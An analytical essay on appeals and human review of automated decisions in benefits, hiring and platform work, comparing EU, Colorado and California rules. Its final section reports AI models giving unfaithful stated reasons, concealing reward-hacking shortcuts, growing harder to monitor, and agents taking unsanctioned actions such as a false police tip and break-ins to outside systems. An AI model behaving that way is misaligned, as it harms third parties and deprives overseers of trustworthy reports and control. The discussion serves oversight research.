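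Polish policymakers promoted the tool for profiling unemployed people as "objective", in contrast with officials' "subjective" assessments, which gave officials little encouragement to overrule it. Fundacja Panoptykon's *Profiling the unemployed in Poland*, a digital rights group's report based on interviews and statistics from 100 labour offices, recommended letting people appeal against their category. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, attributes the end of the profiling in 2019 to a human rights intervention. Outside pressure therefore seems to have achieved more than officials' power to override the tool.

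### How to design a better review

Someone who appeals can give the reviewer a reason to suspect a particular error and evidence of it. Participants in these experiments got neither. Michigan's judges, who could hear from claimants, upheld few of the fraud findings that reached them. But the judges were independent and saw only contested cases, so their record doesn't prove that hearing from claimants was the reason. Still, a reviewer who only reread MiDAS's output would have missed the faxed documents that MiDAS could not search.

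A reviewer therefore needs access to the person affected and the underlying records. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes human involvement as weak evidence of a safeguard unless reviewers have time, authority and information. The Amsterdam appeal court similarly treated Uber's human review as largely symbolic.

Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has formed her own view might reduce its influence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* supports this, since it found that recommendations shifted people's judgment without making it more accurate. The Danish data are evidence against hiding the answer, because recruiters searched more evenly after consulting the software's list, though they may have consulted it for different kinds of vacancies. Hiding the answer is also harder in an appeal, because the reviewer knows the applicant was rejected. An employer could mix appealed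 rejections with applications the software accepted and ask the reviewer to assess them all without seeing their scores.

Written reasons could also help, depending on who has to give them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend letting users justify overrides and checking those overrides for bias, but they did not test this. Their proposal makes sense for recruiters who overrule fair advice to suit their own preferences. In an appeal, however, requiring reasons only for reversals would make it easier to uphold the decision than to reverse it. Michigan's consultants had proposed a similar hurdle for examiners who disagreed with the software. It would be fairer to require reasons for both outcomes and make reviewers respond to the person's main argument, so that they can't uphold a rejection just by repeating the score.

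## Newer rights to human review in the EU, Colorado and California

Lawmakers in the EU, Colorado and California have begun to set standards for human review, such as how long it may take and what the reviewer must look at. These rules have little or no record yet, because EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to adopt the Platform Work Directive into national law, and the main rules in Colorado and California start on January 1, 2027. There appear to be no figures on how many people have used these rights or how many of them won. For now, the rules can only be compared with the ways older appeal systems failed.

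### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* covers people who work through digital platforms, including self-employed drivers and couriers. EU institutions put the number of platform workers at more than 28 million, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on how Germany is implementing the directive.

Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Article 11 then sets out what the platform owes the worker:

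1. The platform gives written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
2. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the training and authority to deal with the case.
3. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a specific written reply within two weeks.
4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.
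5. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean changing the software or abandoning it.

These rights apply even when software only supported a decision, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee approve the software's recommendation. That closes the main gap in Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the directive, the Amsterdam drivers should have received the reasons on the first day, instead of spending years in court to get them.

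The duty to prevent repeated errors is the most unusual part. Michigan's agency had no such duty when judges identified faults in MiDAS. Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. These evaluations could reveal faults affecting workers who never appealed.

But the duty to fix the system depends on a finding that the decision infringed someone's rights, and the platform will usually be the first to judge whether it did. The platform could restore an account as a goodwill gesture without admitting any infringement. A mistaken deactivation may not infringe any right if the worker is self-employed and the contract lets the platform end it freely.

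The requirement for a human decision may also change little by itself. Uber, for example, already says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The directive requires the people who oversee the software to have the authority to override it and protects them from dismissal for doing so, but it doesn't require the person who reviews a decision to be independent of the platform. A worker who is still dissatisfied after the review has to use the courts or any other impartial procedure that national law provides.

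It is unclear which countries met the December deadline. Hungary had not taken any steps when the law firm CMS published *From gig to guarantee*, and Ireland was still working on its legislation when O'Byrne, a lawyer at Arthur Cox, drew up a checklist for employers. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, also described uncertainty about how countries would implement the directive. A directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country writes it into national law. A courier in a country that hasn't done this can't sue her platform for ignoring Article 11, though courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can.

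### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Job applicants outside platform work have weaker rights than platform workers. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (reprinted in Smuha, 2025) lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The high-risk list includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

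If a recruiter reads an application carefully but trusts a mistaken score and rejects the applicant, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't let her contest the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act would at least let her find out that the score mattered. But it doesn't entitle her to a review, so the employer could explain the mistake and leave the rejection in place.

She may also have to wait, because the EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The article is in a different part of the act, on remedies, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those the EU planned to postpone. Until employers have to classify their software, an applicant who asks for an explanation can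 expect a dispute over whether the article applies.

### How Colorado replaced its appeal right

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given people the main reasons for an adverse decision involving a high-risk AI system, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Nobody ever used these rights. The state postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14.

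The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), kept data correction and human review but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Only the dropped parts could have prevented wrong decisions without anyone appealing. Britain made a similar trade when it replaced Article 22.

The new law describes human review in more detail than the old one. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to conduct the review. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available, not "default to the system output", and have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. In hiring, primary evidence would presumably include the application. The experiments on hiring advice suggest that requiring reviewers to consider such evidence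 is sensible.

However, an employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general's draft rules from August listed factors for judging this, including the harm to the person, the employer's size and the availability of qualified reviewers, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. The draft also included a presumption that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. That presumption may not cover someone who missed out on one job. An employer could also argue that it rejects too many people to review their cases, which would weaken the right where software makes the most decisions.

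In employment, the law covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so drivers and couriers who work as contractors have no right to review under it. It also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification. The facial-recognition check that led to Pa Edrissa Manjang losing his Uber Eats account might therefore be exempt even if he were an employee. The law also covers public benefits, but a state agency could argue that a system like MiDAS falls under the fraud-prevention exclusion.

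People can correct false data but not "opinions, predictions, scores", so an applicant with a low score based on correct facts could only ask a human to reconsider the rejection.

### Colorado's deadlines and the presumption that a score mattered

The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, so employers have an interest in saying that it didn't. The rules that the attorney general adopted on November 19 address this, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's newsletter. They presume that the software influenced the decision if the employer looked at its score, ranking or recommendation before or while deciding.

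The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies to her, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. It can't if she just hired the top-ranked candidate. Relevant evidence includes whether she analysed substantial information besides the score, had enough time, knew the subject and had the authority to decide. Decisions that departed from the software's advice also count as evidence.

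The Amsterdam appeal court also put the burden of proof on the company, but Uber had to convince judges. In Colorado, an employer will usually decide for itself that it can rebut the presumption, and then send the applicant nothing. The applicant won't know there was anything to dispute, so only an investigation by the attorney general is likely to test the employer's conclusion. New York City has the same problem with employers that decide their hiring tools need no audit.

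The evidence employers can use resembles one of two options in the August draft. Byte Back thought this option would make it easier for employers to argue that a tool fell outside the law.

If the law applies, the employer has 30 days after the decision to tell the applicant what role the software played and explain her rights. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft by the Colorado Department of Law, would also have required the employer to give specific reasons, the applicant's score if it was a main reason, and any inferences behind the decision. In one of its examples, an employer would have to disclose that it rejected someone because of assumptions about her socioeconomic status, drawn from her work history and where she lived.

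Disclosure could help people like Derek Mobley, who can't tell which of his rejections involved Workday's scores. If every employer that used such a score had to disclose it, an applicant with 100 rejections could see how often the software had rated him badly. The Colorado law leaves existing discrimination claims intact, so he could use the disclosures as evidence in such a claim.

A human review, like a background check dispute, may end after the job is gone. Staney writes that an employer must acknowledge a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. An applicant who waits 30 days for the disclosure and requests a review the day it arrives could get her answer 75 days after the rejection.

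Enforcement is uncertain too. Applicants can't sue under the law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an employer 60 days to correct a violation before going to court. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law in its first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position. Staney adds that a court order in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

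### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

The California Office of Administrative Law approved the state privacy agency's rules in 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). An employer must offer people either an opt-out from automated decision-making or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, and the employer chooses which. An opt-out would protect someone who distrusts the software before it harms her, whereas an appeal helps only if she learns of a bad decision and contests it.

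California's rules apply to far fewer decisions than Colorado's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Small businesses and nonprofits are also generally exempt.

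An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), was much broader. It included software that "substantially facilitates" a human's decision, which would have covered many ranking tools. The agency narrowed the rules after heavy lobbying. Technology companies, civil society groups and Governor Gavin Newsom all took part, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The employment law firm Littler still called the final version the strictest in the country on employers' use of such tools.

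Under a further exception, an employer doesn't have to offer job applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess how well they would do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. The appeal right will therefore matter mainly for decisions such as promotion, suspension and dismissal. Because the rules extend to independent contractors, the right could help a driver whose platform deactivates her without human involvement.

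The exception for hiring leaves the employer to judge whether its own tool works. A rejected applicant who doubts that it does can still ask how the tool processed her information and what output it produced. The answer might give her evidence for a complaint or a discrimination claim, but the employer doesn't have to reconsider her application.

### Which weaknesses the rules address

| Weakness in older systems | EU Platform Work Directive | Colorado | California |
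|---|---|---|---|
| People don't know about the decision | The platform must give notice of serious decisions by the day they take effect | The employer must give notice before using the software and within 30 days of an adverse decision | The employer must give notice before using the software |
| Missing reasons | Written reasons and a contact person | An explanation of the software's role, with more detail under the state's rules | The software's logic and output, on request |
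| Token reviewers | A human must decide to close an account, and overseers need real authority | The reviewer must consider primary evidence and can't use AI | The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision |
| No deadline for review | Two weeks | 45 days | Probably 45 days, with a possible extension to 90 |
| No independent decider | The platform reviews its own decision, but the worker can go to court | The employer reviews its own decision, and the law gives no new right to sue | The employer reviews its own decision, and the worker can't sue under the rules |
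| No duty to fix the system | The platform must prevent similar decisions if it infringed someone's rights | None | None linked to a successful appeal |

As written, the directive is the strongest of the three, but it doesn't help someone applying for an ordinary office job. Colorado's law should help that applicant most, because it requires notice after a rejection without the applicant having to ask. All three leave the first review to the organisation that made the decision, and they give workers weaker rights than Australian drivers have at the Fair Work Commission.

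### Employers' objections

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made the most detailed case against Colorado's rules. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that some duties were unworkable in practice and that the state had published no estimate of their cost. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months between the rules becoming final and taking effect. It considered the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" insufficient because the promise wouldn't bind anyone later. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained of conflicts with existing laws.

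The complaint about timing is fair, because the attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before they were due to start, and a large employer may need to change contracts, software and training. But employers have known since May that they would have to offer human review. The Chamber suggested that human review should be among the first duties to start if the state phased them in. Consumer groups, including the digital rights organisation EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

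The time spent on reviews depends mostly on how many people request them. Suppose an employer's software rejects 10,000 applicants a year and 7% request a review, roughly the share of Michigan fraud findings that people appealed. At half an hour each, the 700 reviews would take 350 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for a person to read every rejected application. That seems manageable for a company of this size. But applicants could be much more likely to request a free review through a link in a rejection email than people in Michigan were to appeal. If half the rejected applicants did so, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, half the time the software saved.

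California's 2024 draft already let employers offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. Littler observed of the draft that many employers use these tools largely to streamline their processes. An appeal that sends many decisions back to a person would reduce that benefit. One reply is that the savings come partly from not examining people's applications, so if many of those people were wrongly rejected, the software was less efficient than it seemed.

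Platforms also argue that explaining fraud decisions teaches people how to cheat. Colorado largely accepted this argument by excluding fraud prevention. This exclusion goes too far, because a false accusation of fraud can do more harm than an ordinary rejection, and the accused person often has evidence the software lacked. A partial explanation, like the one the Amsterdam appeal court ordered, would protect both sides better.

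### The data the new rules will produce

Each January starting in 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report to legislators how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many employers got time to correct a violation. The requirement expires at the start of 2030, so it guarantees only two reports. Neither has to include how many people asked for a human review or how many decisions changed.

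Employers must, however, keep records for three years to show that they complied. The attorney general could ask a sample of large employers how many disclosures they sent, how many reviews they completed and how many rejections they reversed. That would produce the first take-up and reversal rates for automated hiring decisions under any of these laws.

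## What the record implies for overseeing more capable AI

Most of the systems challenged in these cases were simple. Robodebt divided a year's pay by 26, and much of what MiDAS did was compare two wage records. Employers and agencies are now adopting large language models, which read and write text, and agents, which use these models to carry out multi-step tasks. Someone contesting a decision by one of these systems still has to learn of it, get the reasons, file a claim and find a reviewer who can judge it. Some of these steps become easier and others much harder.

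### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU required companies to describe the procedure they "actually applied". An employer can ask a language model why it rejected someone and get a fluent answer in seconds, but that answer may be plausible without describing the procedure the model used.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the answers of 16 models depended on each written step, using tasks such as school mathematics and judging whether a text is positive or negative. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had special training in reasoning, 74% to 88% were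 necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions.

A step in a model's reasoning can be unnecessary without being false, since the model may not need to write anything down to answer an easy question. But a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether the reasons she was given had affected the result.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were instructed to stay faithful to a source document and often did not. With one group of sources, Claude reasoned in 65.1% of cases that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in its output. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning that it had done so, while DeepSeek-V3 usually stayed faithful. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, and a reader could see the problem only by checking the original instruction.

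The same thing could happen if a benefits agency asked a model to summarise a claimant's statement. The model might leave out a part it rated as unreliable and give a plausible reason. A reviewer would need the statement and the instruction as well as the summary.

Training can also make stated reasons less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimated the effect of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The estimate came from an existing training run in which the model sometimes took shortcuts, aiming for a good score without doing the task properly. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

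If the 26% increase refers to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden during training, it kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

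The result is still a warning to anyone designing an appeal system. Suppose an employer keeps adjusting its hiring model until applicants stop winning appeals against the reasons it gives. Its reversal rate would fall whether the decisions had improved or had stayed the same while the reasons became harder to dispute.

Developers report that the newest models' reasoning is becoming harder to use as a check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well outsiders can monitor its reasoning. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative.

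A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by testing the decision instead of relying on the explanation. The iTutorGroup applicant found the alleged age filter by changing her birth date and applying again. With a language model, a reviewer could run the same application 20 times with each of two birth dates and compare the results, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. This would expose a dependence on age even if the model's explanation omitted it. However, the reviewer has to guess which fact to change, and usually only the employer or the vendor can give her access to the exact system that made the decision.

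### Harm that nobody knows to report

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The tip presented the model as someone who might know about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

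Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

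The tip was one of several cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a basic software flaw and working around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified each agency.

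No contestation right would have helped here, because the police never noticed the false tip and so could not object to it. The tip was also not a decision about them. Laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR give rights to the person a decision concerns, but an agent can harm people who have no connection with its user or developer. If the tip had named an innocent man and an investigator had followed it up, the police would have questioned him, and he would have had no reason to suspect that software had written the accusation.

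AI agents could create a similar problem in hiring. A recruiting agent might search a million profiles, write to 50 people and send no rejections. The people it passed over would not know that a vacancy existed. New York City's Local Law 144 does not cover this kind of search, because those people have not applied for a job.

Developers can look for harm that nobody has reported. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this first search missed an incident from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as severe. No tribunal could review records on that scale, and Michigan's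 review of uncontested fraud findings, which was unusually thorough for a public agency, covered 62,784 cases. But Anthropic chose what to look for, and it discovered the false police tip only after publishing the results of the larger search.

### AI-drafted claims and crowded tribunals

AI can also help people who know that something has gone wrong. A worker who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot which tribunal to use, what the deadline is and how to set out her case. This could raise the take-up rate, which was low in most systems where it was measured.

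Australia's Fair Work Commission is already seeing many more claims. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications of all kinds in the ten months to the end of April, only 36 fewer than in the whole previous financial year, itself a record. The Commission expected its workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years. More applicants in dismissal cases now represent themselves, and early research found that a "significant proportion" of them use AI in their applications.

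Enciso's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims 'placing strain'* reports that the Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, linked the growth to dismissal claims written mostly by generative AI. That is plausible, but widespread use of AI among applicants doesn't show how many would not have filed without it. The Commission had not finished its research in May. It also attributed the strain to budget limits, several major cases and a court ruling that gave it about 1,400 extra jurisdictional questions to decide. Drivers and couriers contesting deactivation account for little of the increase. They seem to have filed about nine claims a week in mid-2025, compared with roughly 1,000 a week for the whole Commission in the latest figures.

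The quality of claims does not necessarily fall as their number rises. Al Hussein and Khan both won against Uber without a lawyer, and paperwork may have deterred people like them in the past. But an overloaded tribunal may correct fewer errors even when more wronged people apply. In the example at the start of this reference, 300 of 500 appeals were against wrong decisions, and reviewers caught 80% of those errors. The table shows what could happen if AI doubled the number of appeals.

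| Situation | Appeals | Appeals against wrong decisions | Share of those errors caught | Decisions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI drafting | 500 | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| With AI drafting and more reviewers | 1,000 | 450 | 80% | 360 |
| With AI drafting and half the time per case | 1,000 | 450 | 50% | 225 |

In the last row, 150 more wronged people appeal, but 15 fewer get a correction. The numbers are invented, but they show why funding for reviewers matters as much as help with drafting. Longer queues would also hurt people with good claims. Hotak waited 152 days for a ruling even before the latest increase.

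Making appeals easier to write may also weaken the argument that appeals use people's private knowledge of mistakes. Shavell's version of that argument works best when people with weak cases don't think an appeal is worth the effort. If a chatbot will write a confident appeal for anyone, the reviewer can infer less from the fact that someone has appealed.

The Commission has responded by trying to settle suitable workplace-rights disputes early. Its staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days, and it says many cases end quickly this way. For someone without an income, a quick settlement can be better than a ruling five months later, but it leaves no public decision for the next worker to rely on. The Commission is also considering an AI voice agent to answer its helpline and developing a tool to help staff check workplace agreements, though neither would decide cases.

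### Nevada's AI-drafted appeal rulings

Nevada has gone further by having AI draft the rulings. Its employment agency still had more than 10,000 outstanding unemployment appeals four years after the pandemic began (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that hiring more people was not a simple answer because appeals referees need specialised legal knowledge (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025).

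A referee still holds a hearing at which both sides give evidence. Google's tool then reviews that evidence and the relevant law and drafts a decision, which the referee must approve. Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* reports that the tool retrieves material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. Google is not allowed to see personally identifiable information from the hearings or use the confidential data for other purposes.

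The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the contract requires at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. In the agency's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or failed to use all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems, though getting accurate rulings had taken "a lot longer than we thought".

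Under a 90% standard, 100 of every 1,000 rulings the tool drafts could be wrong. A referee who notices half of those errors would still sign 50 wrong decisions. Nevada doesn't appear to have published an error rate for rulings that referees wrote alone, so it is unclear how this compares with the old process.

The agency says a draft takes about five minutes and the human review another 10 to 30. Without AI, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The tool could therefore slow the simplest cases and save the most time on the hardest ones, where a quick review is also most likely to miss something. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* includes a warning that the state will save the time it wants only if the review is "very cursory".

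State senator Skip Daly also doubted the savings, and feared that staff would grow comfortable with the tool and rely on it. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thought Google's platform was secure but warned that reviewers could trust the drafts too much. Another senator, Dina Neal, objected that the state does not ask claimants for consent. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, adds that claimants may not know AI was involved and can't opt out.

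Sewell answers that a human reviews everything. Nevada's referees are better placed to review a ruling than the people in the hiring experiments were, because they have heard the claimant and can compare the draft with what she told them. Automation bias could still affect them, since they see a complete draft before they write anything. They could reduce that risk by recording their own conclusion before opening the draft.

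A tool trained to follow earlier appeals could also spread their mistakes. If it had found the minority of Australian rulings that accepted Robodebt's income averaging, it might have recommended accepting the method again. But it might also have found the larger number of rulings that questioned the method. Tribunal members could rarely look those rulings up themselves. Searching past rulings for a shared fault seems a better use of AI than drafting new ones.

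There appear to be no published results from live use. NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a favourable account of the project from an association of state technology officials, reports that the tool cut response time by up to 75%. But the agency was still preparing to introduce the tool in March 2026, so this figure probably comes from testing, and it measures only speed. To show whether the safeguard works, Nevada could publish how often referees change the result in a draft, and how often a higher body overturns rulings based on these drafts.

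### How far the comparison with advanced AI holds

The argument that appeals would be a weak safeguard for advanced AI combines points several writers have made about other systems. Citron doubted that hearings could correct faults in software, and Huq would rather rely on audits or an ombudsman than on people noticing that they have been harmed. Davies and Bearman, who do not discuss appeals, want developers to disclose how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, so that a decline in this ability is visible "before failures occur".

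The main reply is that the failures in Michigan and Australia had little to do with how advanced the software was. Judges and tribunal members understood the errors, but the agencies ignored their rulings or never passed them on to anyone who could stop the system. Kyrou thinks Australia's new rules would have caught Robodebt early, and Carney thinks heeding the tribunal would have prevented most of the harm. If they are right, the remedy is to publish rulings and make agencies respond to them, which should work for complicated software too.

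This reply convincingly explains what went wrong in those two cases, but it offers limited reassurance about future ones. The agencies kept using their systems even though anyone could explain the fault in a sentence and check it against a payslip. If a few of a language model's decisions are reversed, each for a different apparent reason, an agency will find it easier to dismiss the reversals as unrelated. New rules for publishing decisions can't help much if no reviewer can identify the common fault.

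Whether an individual appeal works depends more on whether someone can check the system's conclusion than on how capable the system is. A claimant accused of earning money in a week when she was unemployed can disprove it with her bank records, however sophisticated the software, but a rejected applicant can't prove that she would have been good at the job. If the model predicts job performance better than the reviewer does, letting the reviewer overrule it may produce a worse decision. In the European hiring experiment, even the discriminatory model would have picked better performers than the professionals did. Advanced AI will probably make many more judgments that are hard to check, including ones about technical work that few people can evaluate.

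Better AI may also make fewer mistakes. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If an employer's error rate falls from 30% to 3%, each applicant is much better off, and no appeal system in these cases achieved anything similar. But cheap, accurate software also encourages employers to use it more widely. A system that gets 3% of 200,000 adverse decisions wrong makes 6,000 errors, twice as many as one that gets 30% of 10,000 wrong. Reviewers would see those errors so rarely that they might stop looking carefully, as recruiters reportedly did in Dell'Acqua's experiment with good AI.

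### Reports from outside, and checks before release

Appeals can still give developers information that their own tests miss. A claimant knows whether she received a notice, and a driver knows whether he was working on the day of an alleged incident. Developers do act on some outside reports. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and Anthropic then investigated the model's behaviour.

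The institute had expert staff and complete records, whereas a courier who loses her account may not know which company built the model involved. For her appeal to be useful beyond her own case, the platform would have to record the model and version behind each contested decision and pass confirmed errors on to the developer. This matters more when thousands of employers use the same model. Each might see two odd reversals a year and dismiss them, while the developer could see thousands. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, which would let outsiders look for the same pattern without relying on the developer.

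Appeals don't help with harms that can't be reversed or that nobody notices, so other checks have to come before release. An independent tester can run a system on cases with known answers, much as an auditor could have compared Robodebt's averages with real payslips during the pilot. Davies and Bearman also want qualified outsiders to have access to models' raw reasoning and relevant design details. They propose that developers report how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour a monitoring system misses, and how much reading the reasoning adds to watching the model's actions. In their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company had reported every item they asked for, but each item had been reported by at least one of the three.

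Disclosure has the same limit as New York's bias audits, since a company can publish a bad result and still use or release the system. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that reputational pressure may not be enough. A rule that made release depend on the result would be stronger, but someone would have to set a passing result, which New York's council avoided doing for hiring tools.

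Monitoring also has to be switched on. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, OpenAI said its monitoring of their reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Some of the harm in these incidents, including the false murder tip, came from the testing itself, so pre-release tests need their own safeguards. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A simpler precaution for many agents would be to require human approval before they submit a form to anyone outside the company.
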